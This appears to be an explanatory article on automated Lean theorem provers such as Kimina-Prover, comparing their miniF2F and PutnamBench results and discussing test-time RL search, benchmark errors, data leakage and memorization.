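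Part of this advantage may be specific to miniF2F. Leang and colleagues also made an altered version of the benchmark, with two variants of each test problem, to see whether provers depend on the exact statements. All five models they tested did worse on it. The 32B Pythagoras model fell to 85.0% and the 4B model to 83.2%, halving the gap between them. This may be because larger models remember more about well-known competition problems. But the remaining 1.8 points amount to only about nine of the 488 altered statements, and both models had trained on alterations of the same kind, so the evidence is weak.

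Model size seems to matter more on harder problems. The 32B Goedel model solved 43 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, according to the model page *Goedel Prover V2 8B*, and Zhou and colleagues list 25 for the 8B model. The relative gap between the DeepSeek models is wider, with 22 problems for the 671B model and about 9 for the 7B. On miniF2F, the small models already solve most of the problems, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

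Across different provers, model size predicts little about performance. The 4B Pythagoras model beats the 671B DeepSeek model by almost 4 points with 32 attempts, and the April Kimina preview by 17. These comparisons are rougher than those within a pair because groups use different versions of Lean and of the test set. Still, version differences are unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The Kimina team was right that a larger model proves more when the training is the same, but better training data and methods have mattered more since then.

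### General-purpose models

The April paper also reports that the preview clearly outperformed two general-purpose reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on miniF2F. At the time, a model could be good at mathematics in ordinary language and still fail to write Lean that compiled.

General-purpose models have since caught up. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 50 miniF2F problems in two ways. In the first, a model made 32 independent attempts. In the second, it was given its last failed proof and Lean's error message and tried to repair the proof, for up to 32 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, solving 92% of the problems with repair and 86% with independent attempts. Averaged over all 14 models, repair solved 7.7 percentage points more of these problems than independent attempts did.

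With only 50 problems, the uncertainty around 92% runs from roughly 81% to 97%, so the result doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than the best specialized provers on miniF2F. The test also put the specialized Goedel models at a disadvantage by giving them a standard prompt instead of the one they were designed for. Their scores also did not rise between 1 and 32 attempts. Klingner and colleagues suspect that the setting for random variation had not taken effect, which would have made the 32 attempts nearly identical.

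The difference was much larger on miniCTX, a benchmark whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas supplied with the problem, as they do in working mathematics. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of a 50-problem sample when it could repair its proofs. With independent attempts, all three specialized provers (the two Goedel models and Mistral's Leanstral) scored more than 20 points below the weakest general-purpose model. The sampling fault may explain part of the gap for the Goedel models, which did worst, but not for Leanstral. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialized provers have overfitted to benchmarks like miniF2F, whose problems come with little or no context. They did not test Kimina-Prover, but it was also trained on problems of that kind.

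Cost is no longer a clear reason to choose a specialized prover either. The general-purpose models in the test cost at most 7.5 cents per attempt on average. Two open-weight models among them, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, cost less than a cent per correct proof, and Nemotron had the third-best results on miniF2F.

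## How did the score pass 90 percent, and what does that show?

The April preview needed 8,192 attempts per problem to reach 80.7% on miniF2F. The July 2025 release scored 84.0% with only 32 attempts, according to Project Numina and Kimi's model page, *Kimina-Prover-72B*. Leang and colleagues list two higher scores for the same model, 87.7% with more attempts and 92.2% with test-time RL search, which does extra training and search on the problems being solved.

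| Model | Method | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April preview | 32 attempts | 68.85% | 168 |
| April preview | 8,192 attempts | 80.74% | 197 |
| July 72B | 32 attempts | 84.0% | 205 |
| July 72B | more attempts | 87.7% | 214 |
| July 72B | test-time RL search | 92.2% | 225 |

Most of the progress came from a better model. With 32 attempts, the July model proved 37 more problems than the preview had with 32, and 8 more than the preview had with 8,192. Extra sampling then added 9 problems, and the search added another 11.

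### Error fixing

The July model can also revise a failed proof. The public demo shows a "Try to fix" button when a proof does not compile, according to a user in the thread that Bailey opened.

Whether it is better to revise a failed proof or start afresh depends on the problem. *Compile to Compress* (2026) compares several strategies, using Kimina's distilled 8B model and Goedel-Prover-V2. One makes only fresh attempts, another keeps revising the same proof, and a third, random tree search, mixes the two. In n attempts, random tree search makes an expected 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n fresh starts, or about 4.7 for n = 64. The other 59 or so attempts are revisions. Using most attempts on revisions makes sense when fresh attempts nearly always fail but leave something repairable, but not when fresh attempts often solve the problem.

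Random tree search consistently beat both pure strategies when the problems were grouped by difficulty. Adding an estimate of which branches were promising helped further, mostly on hard problems. Over all of miniF2F, revision helped only a little because fresh attempts already solved most of the problems.

### Test-time RL search

The team took the idea from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how AlphaProof generated millions of variants of its hardest problems and learned from them while still working on the originals. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the equivalent of a silver medal. Two days after the April release, Mert Ünsal said in the *Kimina-Prover Preview* thread that the team was considering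 something similar. Ünsal asked which related problems to generate, and suggested intermediate lemmas, special cases and relaxed versions of the problem.

Related problems help because the model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt at a problem fails, but it can learn from an easier related problem that it solves in two of eight attempts. If the related problem is a lemma (a smaller statement that is useful in the main proof), its proof can also become part of the final answer.

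In their survey of the field, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, describe the Kimina method as test-time RL with "adaptive lemma search". In general, a search of this kind works as follows:

1. **Propose.** A model suggests lemmas that might help with the target theorem.
2. **Filter.** The system drops lemmas that are false or useless. It can catch some of the false ones by proving their negations, as the team had done with its training problems.
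3. **Reuse.** The prover attempts the theorem with some of the lemmas available. A lemma that is itself too hard can become a new target with lemmas of its own.
4. **Train.** Lean checks the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely before the next round.

Splitting a proof into lemmas can succeed where sampling whole proofs fails. Suppose a proof has two difficult steps, and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts, independently. A whole proof then succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. If the steps are separate lemmas, Lean can confirm each one as soon as it is proved, and the model needs about 200 attempts on average to get both. This assumes the right two lemmas are already known, and finding them may take most of the effort on a hard problem.

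The 92.2% is not comparable with a pass@32 score. Pass@32 describes a fixed model making 32 independent attempts, whereas in test-time RL search, later attempts build on earlier ones and the model changes between them. The July model available for download is the one that scored 84.0%. Training on test problems is legitimate here because the model receives only the statements and Lean still has to accept every proof. But the 92.2% measures the whole search procedure, including however much computing it used.

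Later comparisons omit that amount. *MechMath* (2026), which presents another prover, lists the number of attempts or model calls for most of its competitors, but gives only the label "TTRL" for Kimina-Prover-72B. Without a budget, we can't tell how many of the 11 extra problems needed lemmas and how many could have been solved by the same amount of plain sampling.

### Faulty problems

A false statement has no proof, so errors in the benchmark can limit the score any system can reach. The team has given different counts of these errors. The paper *Kimina-Prover Preview* has eight corrected statements, while the project's code page, *Kimina-Prover Preview*, mentions "at least 5" wrongly formalized problems, and team member Junqi Liu also said in the forum that there were five. If all eight had been unprovable, no system could have scored above 96.7% on the uncorrected set.

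Correcting the problems was reasonable, and the team published the corrected set so that others could use it. Leang and colleagues used it in 2026. But the correction alone can change a score by up to eight problems, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring systems in published tables.

Some flaws leave a problem provable. In the 1983 AIME problem whose long proof had impressed Kevin Buzzard, the statement declares w a natural number and then adds the redundant but harmless hypothesis that w is at least 0. Other flaws can make a problem easier than the original. Auguste Poiroux, a researcher in autoformalization, had corrected more than 30% of the entries in another benchmark, ProofNet, and found that provers' results and rankings changed slightly.

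Some members of the Lean community thought miniF2F could not be fixed. Kim Morrison wanted to see announcements from teams that had skipped it "because it's a terrible benchmark". Jason Rute proposed running a prover on the negation of every problem to find the remaining false ones.

### Leaked data

The team removed problems that overlapped with miniF2F from the prover's training set. However, according to the paper, the autoformalizer's training data included statements from miniF2F and PutnamBench.

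The leak is indirect. The autoformalizer learned from formal statements, which contain no proofs, and the team filtered its output for overlaps before training the prover. But the autoformalizer could have learned to formalize problems the way miniF2F does, in which case the prover practised on statements written in the test's style. That might raise the miniF2F score a little compared with scores on benchmarks written in other styles, but it would not give the prover any solutions.

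Zhengying Liu added in the *Kimina-Prover Preview* thread that the team had started from the general Qwen2.5-72B instead of the version specialized in mathematics, which was more likely to have memorized mathematical texts. This defence applies only to the large model, because the small April models started from the mathematical version.

The risk of proofs leaking into training data is greater for later models. When Buzzard asked whether a Lean proof of the 1983 problem could have been in the training data, Rute replied that it might be next time, since Buzzard had just posted one online. The team released its miniF2F proofs in a zip file to make them less likely to end up in training data.

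### Memorized solutions

Filtering the Lean training set does not remove solutions written in ordinary language from the model's earlier training. Poiroux pointed out that most miniF2F problems have informal solutions online, which the underlying language model had probably seen. When Kimina-Prover produced a clever idea in its reasoning, it might have been recalling one of these. The benchmark would then measure how well a model translates known proofs into Lean, and would give little evidence of its ability to find new ones. Poiroux also objected to the paper's praise of the model for planning a proof, saying that a model that had memorized the solution "didn't really plan".

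Three people responded to the question of leaks or memorization:

- Jia Li had already told Buzzard that the model was not overfitting. Besides the lack of Lean proofs online, Li cited the long proofs it had found for many problems outside miniF2F that the team had formalized only as statements. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the model copied Lean proofs. It does not address Poiroux's point, because a problem with no Lean proof online can still have a well-known solution in prose.
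- Buzzard replied that translating a human proof into Lean is hard too, and valuable. A machine that could do it reliably could work its way through the research literature.
- Rute agreed that memorization was possible and had warned of it before. But reasoning models trained in much the same way, such as DeepSeek-R1, did fairly well on AIME problems. Rute recommended testing provers on formal versions of competitions immediately after they take place.

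Poiroux accepted Buzzard's point but thought the distinction still mattered, because a model that solved every past IMO problem might still fail on the next one if it had relied on remembered solutions for the planning.

Rute's test is the right one because it uses new problems, whose solutions a model cannot have memorized. Altered problems are a weaker substitute. Leang and colleagues' 32B prover scored about 5 points lower on their altered version of miniF2F, so it did not depend heavily on exact wording. But the original method often still solves an altered problem, so a model that had memorized the method would still do well.

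### PutnamBench and the public demo

In April 2025 the preview solved 10 of the university competition problems in PutnamBench, a harder benchmark, with 192 attempts at each problem. That was about 1.5% of the set and the best published result at the time, though Ünsal added that the model was "still far from solving actually hard Putnam problems". Solutions to Putnam problems are also easy to find online, so the model should have done much better if having seen a solution were enough. Buzzard therefore seems right that turning a known argument into Lean is a serious obstacle. The low score does not rule out memorization on miniF2F, where the arguments are shorter and easier to translate.

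In a later independent comparison, the distilled 8B model from July solved 2.9% of PutnamBench with only 32 attempts, about twice the preview's share. Over the same period, the share of miniF2F that the large model left unsolved fell from 19% to 8%, so the remaining work looks much smaller on miniF2F than on PutnamBench.

The demo gave outsiders a chance to pose their own problems. Ünsal (2025), in *Kimina Prover Preview Demo*, warned that the model specialized in competition problems and might do poorly on advanced mathematics, and that the autoformalizer sometimes produced contradictory hypotheses. (Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of such a statement is worthless.) The results were mixed:

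- Buzzard gave it a homework problem from another thread. The model solved it very quickly, and Buzzard checked separately that the proof compiled.
- Edison Xie tried Problem 1 of the 2002 IMO, and the model failed. Li commented that it was "still very far from solving any IMO level problems".
- In July, David Renshaw used the new model to fill in a missing proof in Compfiles, a collection of formalized competition problems.
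- Fred Rajasekaran's integral, a standard calculus exercise, sent the July model into the 60-page loop described earlier. The user GasStationManager then posted a proof of the same integral by Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model that had access to Lean and a search tool for its library. That proof rests on a ready-made library result about the integral of √(1 − x²).

The last comparison is a single case, but it shows that a prover working alone cannot look up a theorem or test each draft, as Claude could.

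The demo also accepted a proof of an apparently false statement, a faulty translation of a problem about the last digits of 5¹⁰⁰. Li traced the error to the demo's web server, which reported success whenever a check timed out. Rute asked whether the same fault could have affected the published scores. Li said no, and Bailey compiled the released miniF2F proofs, which passed. Anyone with Lean can repeat this check, so the evidence is stronger than for most benchmark results.

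### miniF2F in 2026

Other systems have since solved almost the whole benchmark. The scores below come from Jiang and colleagues, from *MechMath*, and from the BFS-Prover-V2 paper, *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers*.

| System | Score | Problems solved | Main addition to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 92.2% | 225 | lemma search and test-time training |
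| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 92.6% | 226 | revision using Lean's error messages |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 95.08% | 232 | a planner that sets subgoals, and a shared store of proofs |
| Hilbert | 99.2% | 242 | recursive division into subgoals |
| MechMath | 99.2% | 242 | division of the proof into smaller formal problems |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 243 | lemmas proved before the main theorem |

Each group measured its own score, under different conditions. *NanoProof* (2026), which presents a small open prover, notes that such comparisons mix results from different Lean versions, search budgets and ways of counting attempts. The order of the top three is therefore weak evidence of which prover is best.

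None of the systems above 95% relies on long reasoning alone. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, is closest to the Kimina preview because it also reasons at length and writes whole proofs, but it can prove lemmas first. Given an equation for an unknown function f, for example, it might conjecture that f never takes the same value twice, prove that, and keep it for the main proof. Sampling reasoned proofs alone has reached 87.7% with the July Kimina model and 88.9% with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

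Breaking problems up also takes much less compute than it did. MechMath made at most 512 model calls per problem, compared with about 11,300 for Hilbert. On the problems it could not solve in one turn, its successful runs averaged 57.6 calls and 549,000 tokens. The Kimina preview could use up to a million tokens on 32 attempts, and 260 million on 8,192. Compute per token varies between models, and the MechMath figure is an average while the Kimina figures are upper limits, but these differences don't easily explain a gap of several hundred times between 549,000 and 260 million.

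Smaller provers have used the same approach. In July 2025, *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached 86.1% with small models by combining informal reasoning, auxiliary lemmas and feedback from Lean. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work in this way, revising failed proofs with the help of Lean's messages and similar proofs retrieved from a growing store. The 32B version came first on three of five Lean benchmarks and second on the other two, according to its model page.

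At this level miniF2F can no longer separate the best systems, and most of its problems were never very hard. *Reap* (2026) reports that a lightweight model that searches for proofs step by step solved 195 problems with 32 attempts, only two fewer than the Kimina preview's best. Of the 151 problems this model solved at all three stages of training, 49% had a one-step proof.

Numina has moved on to general-purpose models that use Lean as a tool. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a system for formalizing mathematics in which a leading model coordinates the work and cheaper models search for the proofs. To choose among the cheaper models, the team tested them on 52 lemmas from four finished projects, including the finite Ramsey theorem and the fundamental group of the circle. Each model had one attempt per lemma, with up to 80 turns and 30 minutes to run Lean and revise. ByteDance's Doubao Seed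 2.1 Turbo proved all 52 for 8 cents each. The model may have seen these known results in some form, but they are the kind of mathematics that Ünsal had warned the Kimina demo might not handle.
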